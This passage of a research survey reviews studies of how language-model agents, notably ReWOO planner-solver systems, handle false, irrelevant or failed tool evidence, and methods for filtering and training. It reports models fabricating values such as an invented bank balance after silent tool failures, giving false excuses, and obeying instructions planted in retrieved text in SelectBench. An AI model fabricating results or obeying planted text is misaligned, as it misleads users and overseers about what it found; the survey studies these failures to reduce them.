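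- Another task required a site whose battery storage was online in June. The agent retrieved a record that listed the false answer's battery as under maintenance, but gave that answer anyway.
- In a supplier task, the records showed that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that Rook Machining had received a delivery time of 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The agent retrieved the record of the late delivery twice. After nine searches, four more than in the clean condition, it answered "Rook Machining".

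The first run failed because it had no refutation, but the other two failed despite having one. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common each failure is. But the supplier run does show that a longer search doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### When a search stops too early

*DRNOISE* also includes a mathematical model of how early stopping leads to false answers. In its simplest case, an agent needs *m* successful checks to obtain a refutation. Before each check, there is a probability *s* that it stops and gives the false answer. If it completes every check, it always answers correctly. The probability of a false answer is:

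1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

If the agent has three checks to make and a 20% chance of stopping before each, it completes all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. It gives the false answer the other 48.8% of the time. The same agent could score 100% in the clean condition, where there is no ready-made answer to stop at. A clean score is therefore a poor predictor of how the agent will behave when a false answer is available.

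Allowing more searches wouldn't help this agent, because it ends the search itself. Lowering the chance of stopping to 5% would cut the risk to 14.3%. The risk is greater if some searches find nothing. If each search has a 50% chance of making progress, and the agent still stops 20% of the time, it finds the refutation in only 29.6% of cases, even with no limit on searches.

This is a worst case, since an agent that stops early might decline to answer or guess correctly. The researchers didn't estimate *s* for any real model. GPT-5.4's shorter searches in the noisy condition are consistent with early stopping, but the summary could also have changed what the model searched for.

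A system can use a rule, instead of the model's judgment, to decide when to stop searching. *HALT* (2026) describes a rule that lists the claims needed to answer a question and ends the search only when retrieved sentences match each one. This should reduce early stopping, but a matching sentence can still be false.

### When the evidence is already fixed

By the time a ReWOO solver runs, its prompt either contains a refutation or doesn't. An instruction to the solver therefore can't change *r*, only what the solver does in each case.

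*DRNOISE* includes a test that puts GPT-5.4 in a position close to the solver's, with no search tool and all of a task's records provided at once. The model answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false summary and 91 with it. In eight of the nine errors, it gave the summary's answer. When it had to search for the evidence itself, it answered only 12 correctly.

The model was able to solve most of the tasks it failed while searching. With the search tool, it abandoned the correct answer for the false one on 68 tasks. When given all the records, it failed only nine tasks in total, so it must have solved at least 59 of those 68. The difference can't all be attributed to early stopping, though, because supplying the records also removed the background documents and changed the task format.

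A real solver will rarely have such complete evidence. If the planner sends a worker the question "Which supplier met both conditions?", the worker may return only the trade article, and the solver will have no records to check it against. The solver is much more likely to be able to check the article if the plan requests the certificate dates and delivery times.

The agent also did much better when the true evidence was as easy to read as the false evidence. In another test with the search tool, the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer directly. Noisy accuracy rose from 12 to 63, and commission errors fell from 84.0% to 35.8%.

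Zhu and colleagues' results are less encouraging for a solver that reads its evidence last. The false conclusion was endorsed in 40.5% of reports when the fake documents appeared in an agent's first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a fake document early has time to find better evidence, but a ReWOO solver always reads its evidence at the final stage.

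This result is very different from the test in which GPT-5.4 had all the records in its prompt and chose the false summary on 8% of tasks. The difference is probably because *DRNOISE* always included records that contradicted the summary. Zhu and colleagues' fakes often made claims that ordinary sources wouldn't address, such as an invented feature in a chemistry program, so an agent could collect a lot of reliable material without finding anything that refuted them. A solver can handle a false claim much more easily if the workers have also fetched evidence against it.

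### Wrong hints and decisive passages

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (November 2026) tested false claims that appeared in the conversation instead of in a document. They asked four open models difficult questions without evidence and recorded their wrong answers. They then asked the questions again, giving each model its own wrong answer as a hint. The hint was presented as a hedged guess from the assistant, a confident statement from the assistant, or a claim that the user insisted on and wanted confirmed. Some prompts also included passages from sources that contained the right answer.

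When the models had those passages and no search tool, a confident hint lowered accuracy by at most two points for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, and to 40.3% when the user insisted. Insistence also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

A smaller test compared excerpts that settled the question with excerpts on the same topic that didn't. It covered nine questions, each asked twice, and added a fifth, much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With a wrong hint and the unhelpful excerpts, no model gave more than one correct answer out of 18. With the decisive excerpts, each model gave between 13 and 18 correct answers, within one of its score without the hint. No model repeated the hinted answer in any of the 180 responses with decisive excerpts.

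An instruction to verify had much less effect. It told the model to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis, find the most relevant evidence, and decide whether that evidence supported the answer, contradicted it or left it open. Each row of the table covers 72 responses, half of them with decisive excerpts. "Unreadable" responses had no answer in the required format.

| Model and position of the evidence | Instruction | Correct | Hinted answer | Other wrong answer | Declined | Unreadable |
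|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, user message | Standard | 33 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5, user message | Verify | 33 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 5 |
| Nemotron, user message | Standard | 31 | 12 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Nemotron, user message | Verify | 29 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Nemotron, system message | Standard | 24 | 4 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Nemotron, system message | Verify | 13 | 1 | 32 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B, system message | Standard | 27 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
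| Qwen3-4B, system message | Verify | 32 | 1 | 26 | 13 | 0 |

Only Qwen3-4B gave more correct answers with the instruction, and it also gave many more wrong answers of other kinds. But the number of correct answers doesn't measure everything the instruction could achieve. For half of the responses, the model had no decisive excerpt, and declining was the best it could do. A model could therefore expect at most about 36 correct answers, and Qwen3.5 was already close to that. Nemotron declined more often with the instruction, which may have been an improvement.

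Nemotron's drop from 24 to 13 looks like real harm, though scoring may account for part of it. Unreadable responses rose from 1 to 12. Under the standard instruction, the scorer had also marked several correct numbers wrong because Nemotron added units, as in "115 students".

Pagadala and colleagues also gave two of the models a search tool. Compared with an unhelpful passage, placing a decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Putting the right page at the top of the first search results had a smaller effect, because the models opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs.

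Nemotron also had the opposite problem to stopping early. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit, then returned no answer.

### Working out what an answer implies

The decisive passages in the hint study stated the answer or came close to it. Models do worse when they have to infer what a piece of evidence rules out. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models experiment on simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block a gene and observe the effect before naming the fault. Where several faults fitted the initial symptoms and experiments could tell them apart, 91% of sessions included at least one experiment that did. Only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis.

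To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete logs of earlier experiments. When the prompt included two possible faults and the result each would produce in every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predicted results, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find the decisive experiment in a long log, but they had trouble working out what result each fault would produce.

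The same step would have exposed the error in the comic book run, because a 1989 comic doesn't fit with the sale of its film rights in 1983. A solver prompt could include an instruction to list what must be true if the proposed answer is right, then compare that list with the evidence. Gogleva and colleagues supplied the predictions themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how well a model would follow such an instruction.

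Such a prompt would also need to allow for inconclusive evidence. When two faults predicted almost the same result, the models recognized only 30% to 53% of the time that the experiment couldn't distinguish them. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was closer to the observed result, even though the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

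## When a tool returns nothing usable

Sometimes a tool returns *unusable evidence*, a result that contains no valid value for the question. For example, a search fails, a database returns a blank, or a number arrives as garbled text. A solver can skip an irrelevant passage and read the next one, but if the only tool with access to the answer returns a blank, the solver may have no other evidence to use.

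Stored knowledge can be a good fallback, as it should have been for many of the questions in Xu and colleagues' test where every tool returned "No evidence found." But a model can't know from its training how much money is in a customer's account today. For questions like that, it should report the failure, even though the user gets no answer.

### An unreadable bank balance

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *signalled* failure, the tool reports that the call didn't work, for example with the status "error" and a timeout message. In a *silent* failure, the tool reports success, but the value is missing or useless.

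Their example is a silent failure. A user asks for the balance of an account, and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value `#Zx!!`. The model can reply in four ways:

| Reply | Example | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value." | Learns that the lookup failed |
| False excuse | "I am not able to access account balances." | Believes that the system can't look up balances |
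| Hedged answer | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." | Gets a useless value with a caution |
| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30." | Believes a made-up figure |

A reply that repeats the garbled text as the balance without a warning also counts as a fabrication. Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and false excuses "dishonest". The term describes the content of the reply and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

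An excuse such as "I can't access that" is true if the tool was never meant to supply the information. This was the case for 336 of the study's 1,024 test items, so the main analysis uses the other 688.

### Signalled failures got honest reports

The items cover 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results, with eight types of failure in each. All the accounts and patients are invented, so the model can't answer from stored knowledge. The researchers forced the model to call the tool, then returned the same unusable result on every retry. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a "deployment" prompt instructing it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

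| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

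Of the 688 replies, 97 (14.1%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. The six silent failures averaged 18.8% dishonest replies. None of the 172 signalled failures led to a dishonest reply.

The 45.3% fabrication rate for redacted values includes replies like "The balance is [REDACTED]" as well as invented amounts, and the published rates don't separate the two. A person would probably notice that the "[REDACTED]" reply is useless, but the software in a planner-solver system might paste it straight into the next tool call.

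Without the instruction to rely on the tool, 10.17% of replies were still dishonest, so the instruction wasn't the only cause. A stronger version of it produced a rate of 12.06%, slightly lower than the original did. The original instruction raised fabrication by 5.5 points for the main model and by more for the other three models in the study: 17.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b.

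Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found no instructions for handling a failed tool. They tested three of the prompts and found that 24.67% of replies were dishonest with CrewAI's, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. The first two figures come from a different procedure that included the items outside the tools' scope, so they aren't directly comparable with the third.

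### Giving the model something else to write

The researchers then tried three changes to the deployment prompt. The last two columns count the items whose reply changed from dishonest to acceptable, or the reverse.

| Change | Dishonest replies | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% | | |
| Add an instruction to verify the result | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
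| Require a line that declares retrieval OK or FAILED before the answer | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

All three changes add an instruction to check the result, but only the last specifies what to write if the check fails. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a prompt has to include an alternative to answering. On this reading, a model told only to check the result may notice the problem and still produce an answer, because it was asked for one. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when models wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then answered with the tool's wrong one.

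The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The successful instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, and this list closely matches the failures in the benchmark. The instruction also makes the model commit to a judgment before it starts the answer. Adding the same list to the plain verification instruction would show how much of the improvement came from naming a failure state.

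A bigger limitation is that every tool result in the study was unusable, so "FAILED" was always the right declaration. The study therefore can't show how much needless doubt the line would cause when a tool works.

The line removed about 13 dishonest replies per 100 failures. If it also made the model reject even one in every 100 good results, it would prevent more errors than it caused only if at least 7% of results were unusable. This threshold treats the two errors as equally bad. A bank would presumably prefer several unnecessary failure reports to one invented balance, which would lower the threshold.

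The evidence is also narrow, coming mostly from one model and artificial tools. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was from the same family as the model it judged, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30 replies. The line also worked less well in the other frameworks, cutting dishonest replies from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt and from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's.

Software can also read the declaration without interpreting the rest of the reply. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of replies marked FAILED were honest reports, while almost half of the replies without the line contained a fabricated value, so a missing line is a warning. Asking another model to look for hidden failures is much less reliable. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well five model judges could detect an agent's false claims of success. In one of the two benchmarks, no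 judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### When an empty result is the answer

An empty result can be correct. If a customer made no returns last year, a search for their returns that year should come back empty. A broken search can produce the same output, so the model has to tell the two apart.

Some fabrication rates are hard to interpret because they can include reasonable replies. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models silent failures from simulated business tools, and classed 56.6% of the replies as fabrications. But the category includes replies such as "no transactions found". One question was whether a customer had any returns or cancellations last year, and in one version the tool reported success with an empty list. "No" is a reasonable answer to that, even though the researcher knew the tool was broken.

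The ambiguity also occurs in commercial services. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a live database of people for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service reported success for both codes they tried, but "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none because the service didn't recognize the term.

In 94 test runs with services like this, the model's search ended with no results. In 41% of those runs, the model told the user there was nothing to find, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. Models tried another search term in only 11 of the runs and never found one that worked.

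A better description of the tool prevented the failure. When the description gave only one example of an accepted term, the models chose an unrecognized term in all 88 attempts. After Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable definition, they did so in none of 89 attempts. In ReWOO, a list like this would have to be in the planner's prompt, because the solver can't repair the query.

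A vague cautionary instruction can also replace one kind of bad reply with another. When Singh added a sentence about protecting privacy and data security to the prompt, false excuses rose from 1 of 396 replies to 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 involved medical records. One reply attributed a missing allergy history to "privacy and security protocols", although neither the prompt nor the tool restricted access to it.

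### Partial results

A result can also be incomplete but still let a model produce an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models on tasks with real files and databases. In one task, the tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

In a test of whether the content of a failed result matters, the tasks stayed the same and only the tool's output changed. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. With a denial, the rate ranged from zero for DeepSeek-V4 to 33% for the small Llama-3.1-8B, so a clear error message doesn't guarantee an honest report from a weak model.

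In Sethi and colleagues' study, cut-off responses were the least harmful of the silent failures. The two results are compatible because its cut-off responses ended before the requested value, whereas half a table still contains numbers to add.

Telling the agent to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the fabrication rate across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. As Kaynar and colleagues point out, the instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed anything missing. Requiring the agent to declare OK or FAILED would probably have the same weakness, since an agent that hadn't noticed the gap would write "OK". If the plan stated how many rows to expect, the solver could check the result against that number.

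Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised their fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%. ReWOO's ban on extra words could also increase fabrication in a solver that doesn't reason separately before it replies.

### Noticing a failure and recovering from it

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents notice a tool failure separately from what they do about it, using six models in 1,920 runs of multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. Such values are false evidence, which is harder to spot than a blank or `#Zx!!`. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

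Kraishan also added a line to the prompt of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking them to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected the wrong values about as often with the line (59.6%) as without it (60.6%). Like the weakest of Sethi and colleagues' three changes, the line didn't specify what to do if the check failed. But the models' main failure here was not noticing the wrong values, and a named failure state might not fix that.

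Models with a separate reasoning mode did no better overall than the ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally well.

A run counted as recovered if it left the files, bookings or accounts in the state that the same model had reached without a fault. Runs given a wrong value matched that state 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. This small gap can understate the harm of silent errors, because a wrong value that an agent only reads can spoil its report without changing any files. A solver produces only a report, so this measure would miss most of the damage.

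*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. Some failures were explicit errors, and others were well-formed results that made no sense, such as a negative stock count. Either kind could be temporary or permanent. An agent recovered if it tried again, found another route, or stopped when no route was left. The table gives average recovery rates when the prompt warned of failures.

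| Failure | Explicit error | Nonsensical result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The tasks most like the bank balance example have a single route and a permanent error, so the only correct response is to stop and report the error. When a standard prompt told the agent to complete every sub-task, the models did this in 1% to 9% of tasks. When the prompt instead told the agent to stop and report which step had failed if no available approach would work, success rose from 6% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 5% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 9% to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

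This supports the idea that a prompt should name an alternative to answering, although the second prompt also warned about bad data and mentioned other combinations of tools. The low scores don't show that the agents lied about the error, because an agent could fail these tasks by continuing to call tools after it.

### A failure line for the solver

ReWOO's solver prompt has no failure option. The studies above suggest adding one, but they tested agents that call tools themselves, so the following wording for a solver is an untested inference:

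> Before you answer, write "evidence: OK" or "evidence: FAILED". Write FAILED if the answer needs a value that no step supplied, and name the step that should have supplied it. An error, a blank, a placeholder or unreadable text is not a value. After FAILED, write either "From memory:" followed by an answer you are confident of, or "No answer".

The prompt would have to drop the ban on extra words and apply the instruction to answer according to the evidence only after "OK". The "From memory" option is an addition to Sethi and colleagues' design. Their questions were about invented accounts, while ReWOO's solver also gets trivia questions that it may be able to answer without evidence. Labelling those answers lets the user or the software treat them differently.

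The condition about a value that "no step supplied" matters in cases like the Melanie C run, where the Wikipedia search failed but a worker model still returned the right name. A rule that declared failure whenever any step failed would discard that answer. The line wouldn't have caught the comic book error, because "The Rocketeer." looks like a usable value.

A first test could repeat the experiment in which every tool returned "No evidence found." and measure whether accuracy gets closer to what the model scores without evidence. It would also need runs with working tools, to count how often the solver wrongly writes "FAILED".

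Software could flag some unusable results before the solver runs. A tool's error status can get lost on the way to the solver, so the software could replace the result with "STEP FAILED: timeout". It could also flag blanks and redacted values that simple rules can recognize. Sethi and colleagues propose turning silent failures into signalled ones in this way because their model reported signalled failures honestly. However, simple rules can't tell whether an empty list means that nothing matched or that the service couldn't interpret the search.

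## Filtering and training for unreliable evidence

Simple software rules can catch an empty result or an error code, but not a readable passage about the wrong person. Some methods therefore add a step that checks the evidence before the model answers, and others retrain the model. Most of these methods target irrelevant evidence, and few of their tests include false evidence.

### Writing notes on each passage

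Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, had a model write a short note on every retrieved passage before it answered. The note takes one of three forms:

- The passage answers the question, so the model answers from it.
- The passage gives useful background, so the model combines it with stored knowledge.
- The passage is irrelevant, so the model answers from stored knowledge or writes "unknown".

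Yu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on example notes that GPT-4 wrote for 10,000 questions. When none of the passages contained the answer, average accuracy on three question sets rose from 39.7% to 47.7%. When every passage contained it, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.7%. On questions about recent news, the rate at which the model declined to answer rose from 6.1% to 15.0%, but its rate of correct answers fell from 15.6% to 13.7%.

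GPT-4 could also write notes without special training. On TriviaQA, it scored 74.2% without retrieved passages, 70.6% with them and 74.6% with notes. The notes therefore recovered the accuracy lost to retrieval but added only 0.4 points beyond that.

Writing notes raised the trained model's average time per question from 0.6 seconds to 12 seconds. Yu and colleagues avoided this delay by training the model on a mixture of notes and direct answers, then having it answer directly. This worked slightly less well than writing notes.

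None of the three forms fits a passage that gives a wrong answer to the question. In the comic book run, "Dave Stevens." would get the first kind of note.

### Grading passages and searching again

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave the reading to a separate, much smaller model. Their system works as follows:

1. The small model scores each passage against the question, from −1 to 1.
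2. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system splits the passages into short strips, drops the irrelevant strips and joins the rest.
3. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all, turns the question into keywords and searches the web.
4. In all other cases, it uses both the strips and the web results.
5. A language model answers from whatever text remains.

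Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system around Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. On 1,385 questions about obscure subjects, grading without web search raised accuracy from 51.4% to 54.4%. Adding a Wikipedia search lowered it to 53.2%. This drop is hard to reconcile with another reported result, that the search raised accuracy from 19.3% to 23.0% on the questions where the grader was unsure.

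Accuracy was 78.1% on the questions where the grader approved at least one passage. Yalavarthi counts this as a 26.7-point gain over the ungraded system, but these questions had the best passages, so the ungraded system probably did well on them too.

Yalavarthi also looked at which words influenced the grader in nine examples and found that it mostly matched names. It approved a passage about Henry Feilden for a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, but gave a low score to a correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?" On questions about people's religion, the grader usually approved the passages, but the system answered only 5.0% correctly. The passages may have been about the right person without mentioning religion. The grader would presumably also approve a false passage about the right person.

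In ReWOO, the software could grade each worker's result before pasting it into the next call. This might stop some errors from spreading, but it wouldn't have helped in the comic book run. Polito's biography was a perfect match for a search for Polito, but it didn't contain a fact that the next step needed.

### Comparing passages with what the model recalls

*Astute RAG* (2024) treats the model's stored knowledge as one more source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes the method in three stages. First, the model writes passages from memory alone. Second, it sorts these and the retrieved passages, each labelled "internal" or "external", into a smaller set. It notes which ones agree or conflict and removes those that look unreliable, and it can repeat this stage several times. Finally, it writes an answer for each group of passages and picks the most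 reliable one, based on the sources, how many passages agree, how thorough they are and its own confidence.

A passage from memory gives the model something to compare a false passage with, which notes and grading for relevance don't. In the comic book run, a passage from memory about comics of 1989 might have mentioned *The Crow*. The method can't help with a fact the model doesn't know, such as a bank balance. Counting agreement can also mislead the model if the "external" passage is actually the answer of a worker model that shares the solver's mistakes.

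### Detecting gaps and conflicts inside the model

A model's activations may reflect a problem with its evidence even if its answer doesn't mention it. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to sort evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before the model writes anything. They trained one classifier per layer on the activations at the prompt's last token and kept the layer that gave the best results on separate questions, which was usually near the middle of the network.

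Across 16 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the classifier was right 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the models scored close to 33% when prompted instead to refuse or report a conflict. The main exception was gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the test, which scored 82% with either its best prompt or the classifier.

The classifier can't identify which of two conflicting passages is right, and it has no category for a false passage that nothing contradicts. Huq and colleagues replaced the real names in their documents with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. Every passage they labelled "sufficient" therefore gives an answer that is false in the real world. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can find an answer in its documents, but a solver that relied on the classifier would accept a false passage if no other passage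 contradicted it.

### Keeping the evidence that failed

Most filters throw away what they reject. Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, published in April, keep it with a label. Their system repeats a cycle of up to five or six rounds:

1. Split the question into smaller ones and retrieve five documents for each.
2. Turn each document into a short record with a label (supportive, contextual or irrelevant), a summary, any useful extract and a confidence score.
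3. Add every record to a permanent pool, including the irrelevant ones.
4. Check whether the pool is enough to answer the question. If so, answer it.
5. If not, list what is missing, what conflicts and which lines of search proved useless, then write a new query from that list.

If the pool is still inadequate after the last round, the system can decline to answer. The table shows percent accuracy with GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 questions each from ASQA, which has ambiguous questions that need long answers, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has questions that need facts from several articles.

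| Version | ASQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, one search | 41.3 | 40.4 |
| Full system, five rounds | 49.5 | 65.1 |
| Full system, irrelevant records discarded | 45.0 | 60.6 |
| Full system, raw documents instead of records | 35.3 | 56.9 |

Keeping the irrelevant records raised scores by 4.5 points on both sets. On ASQA, five rounds of raw documents gave worse results than a single ordinary search, so collecting more text hurt results unless the system sorted it.

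A ReWOO solver would benefit less from the irrelevant records, because they mainly guide the next search and the solver can't search. Short labelled records could still make its evidence easier to use.

Dong and colleagues report that the system's scores fell only slightly when random documents made up about 70% of its evidence. That is a mild test, since Mazuryk and colleagues found that random passages did little harm even to ordinary models. The system would probably label a false document "supportive" if it answered the question, and it would detect a conflict only if it also found a supportive document that contradicted the false one.

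### Training on mixed evidence

If every passage in a model's training is useful, the model can learn to copy, because copying always works. Adding irrelevant and false passages while still rewarding the true answer encourages selectivity. In an early step in this direction, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues trained models to give the correct answer despite distracting passages (*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, 2023).

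In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested a released model of this kind on seven question sets. It averaged 56.1%, while Llama 2 13B without the training averaged 59.9%. The trained model did better on only two of the sets. This isn't a clean test of the method, because a released model may not suit another team's prompts.

The proportions in the mixture also matter. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on mostly reliable descriptions, and the networks kept discounting the descriptions even when all of them were correct. A solver trained on passages that are false half the time could similarly end up discounting results from a good search tool.

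### Rewarding selective use of evidence

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. It introduces SelectBench, a set of questions whose search results mix true evidence with planted text, including wrong summaries, facts about similarly named things, outdated information, and instructions addressed to the model.

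For each question, Qwen3.5-4B made eight attempts. It had to call a search tool, which always returned the same mixed text, and then answer. The basic reward was:

- −1 if the model didn't use the tool, adopted a forbidden phrase from the planted text or obeyed a planted instruction
- +1 if it avoided all of these and gave a correct and complete answer
- 0 in all other cases, including a refusal when the answer was available

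Long outputs lost up to one more point. The score of zero for refusals matters because Qwen3.5-4B rejected all the retrieved material in 55% of pilot cases with unsafe content, and the 9-billion-parameter version did so in 70%.

One training run assigned rewards with text-matching rules, and the other used a language model as the judge. The test had 325 new questions, 275 of which came with a planted instruction.

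| Result | Before training | Trained with rules | Trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete answers | 276 | 276 | 282 |
| Correct answers with a forbidden phrase | 203 | 193 | 196 |
| Strict successes | 73 (22.46%) | 83 (25.54%) | 86 (26.46%) |
| Obeyed a planted instruction | 14 | 18 | 16 |

*Strict success* requires a working tool call, a correct and complete answer, no forbidden phrase and no obedience to a planted instruction. Before training, the model answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the low strict success percentages don't mean that planted text misled it on three quarters of them. Nearly all the difference between correct answers and strict success comes from the ban on forbidden phrases, which also covers the model's reasoning.

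The rule allows a forbidden phrase when a word such as "not" or "false" is nearby, but it can't reliably distinguish mentioning a claim from believing it. If "Dave Stevens" were a forbidden phrase, the reply "One result names Dave Stevens, but the 1989 comic is by James O'Barr" would fail, although it is correct and tells the user about the conflict.

Training with rules produced ten more successes, all from fewer forbidden phrases; the number of correct answers didn't change. Neither version's improvement is statistically significant after correction for the study's nine comparisons, and each version had only one training run. Resistance to planted instructions didn't improve. The training did no measurable harm to general knowledge or to performance on clean HotpotQA questions, at least in the version trained with a judge. The training may have been too light to change much.

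### Choosing which neurons to train

Lee and colleagues tried to find the parts of the network that deal with good and bad passages, and to train only those. Their method, NeuRIT, dates from April 2026. A *neuron* here is one unit in a multilayer perceptron. The method has four steps:

1. Pair about 400 HotpotQA questions with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and estimate how much each neuron's response to the document affects the prediction.
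2. Select 100 neurons that matter mostly for relevant documents, 100 that matter mostly for irrelevant ones and 30 that matter for both.
3. Train only the 100 "irrelevant" neurons, so that the model ends its reply immediately when the documents are useless.
4. Train all 230 neurons, along with the three layers where the "irrelevant" and shared neurons are most concentrated, to summarize only the relevant parts of mixed documents.

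The average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on seven question sets rose from 60.1% to 66.3%, compared with 64.2% for the strongest rival training method. On five of the sets, Step 3 alone reduced accuracy from 62.1% with no training to 61.2%, probably because the model disregarded passages that were partly useful. Both stages together gave 68.5%.

The neurons were more useful for choosing which layers to train than as training targets themselves. Accuracy was still 68.2% when Lee and colleagues left the neurons out of step 4 but kept the three layers. It was only 63.7% when they used random neurons to choose the layers. In Llama-3-8B, the "irrelevant" and shared neurons clustered in the last three layers, so training those layers without searching for neurons might work nearly as well.

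When the documents didn't contain the answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. This measure gives no credit for declining to answer, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to decline when it should. Lee and colleagues tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters.

NeuRIT has no training step for handling false evidence. The example summaries in step 4 rely only on the documents, so a summary modeled on them should include a relevant claim even if it is false.

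### A direction for context or stored knowledge

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single internal setting that determines whether a model follows its context. They used prompts with a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by a question about the capital. They told the model either to ignore the context, so the right answer was Paris, or to use only the context, so it was London.

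They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow both instructions. They then copied attention outputs between runs that differed only in the instruction, and found that layers 12 to 16 were enough to switch the answer. At layer 16, they searched for one direction *u* in the model's list of numbers *h* that carried the choice. To set the choice by hand, they removed whatever *h* had along that direction and put in a fixed amount *c*:

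*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

Here *u* has length 1. Setting *c* = 6 makes the model follow the context, and setting *c* = −6 makes it use stored knowledge. When the instruction was deleted and only *c* was changed, the trained model gave both correct answers for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction. Using the same direction, the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had never been trained on the task, got both answers right 73% of the time, far more often than with the written instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral.

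The method worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context, and less well when it had to reason from a false premise. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so outside developers can't use it on a closed model.

Similar controls had mixed success in later work. *REAL* (2025) reports substantial gains for Llama 3 8B on questions with conflicting evidence, while *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports that code generation results varied by task and model.

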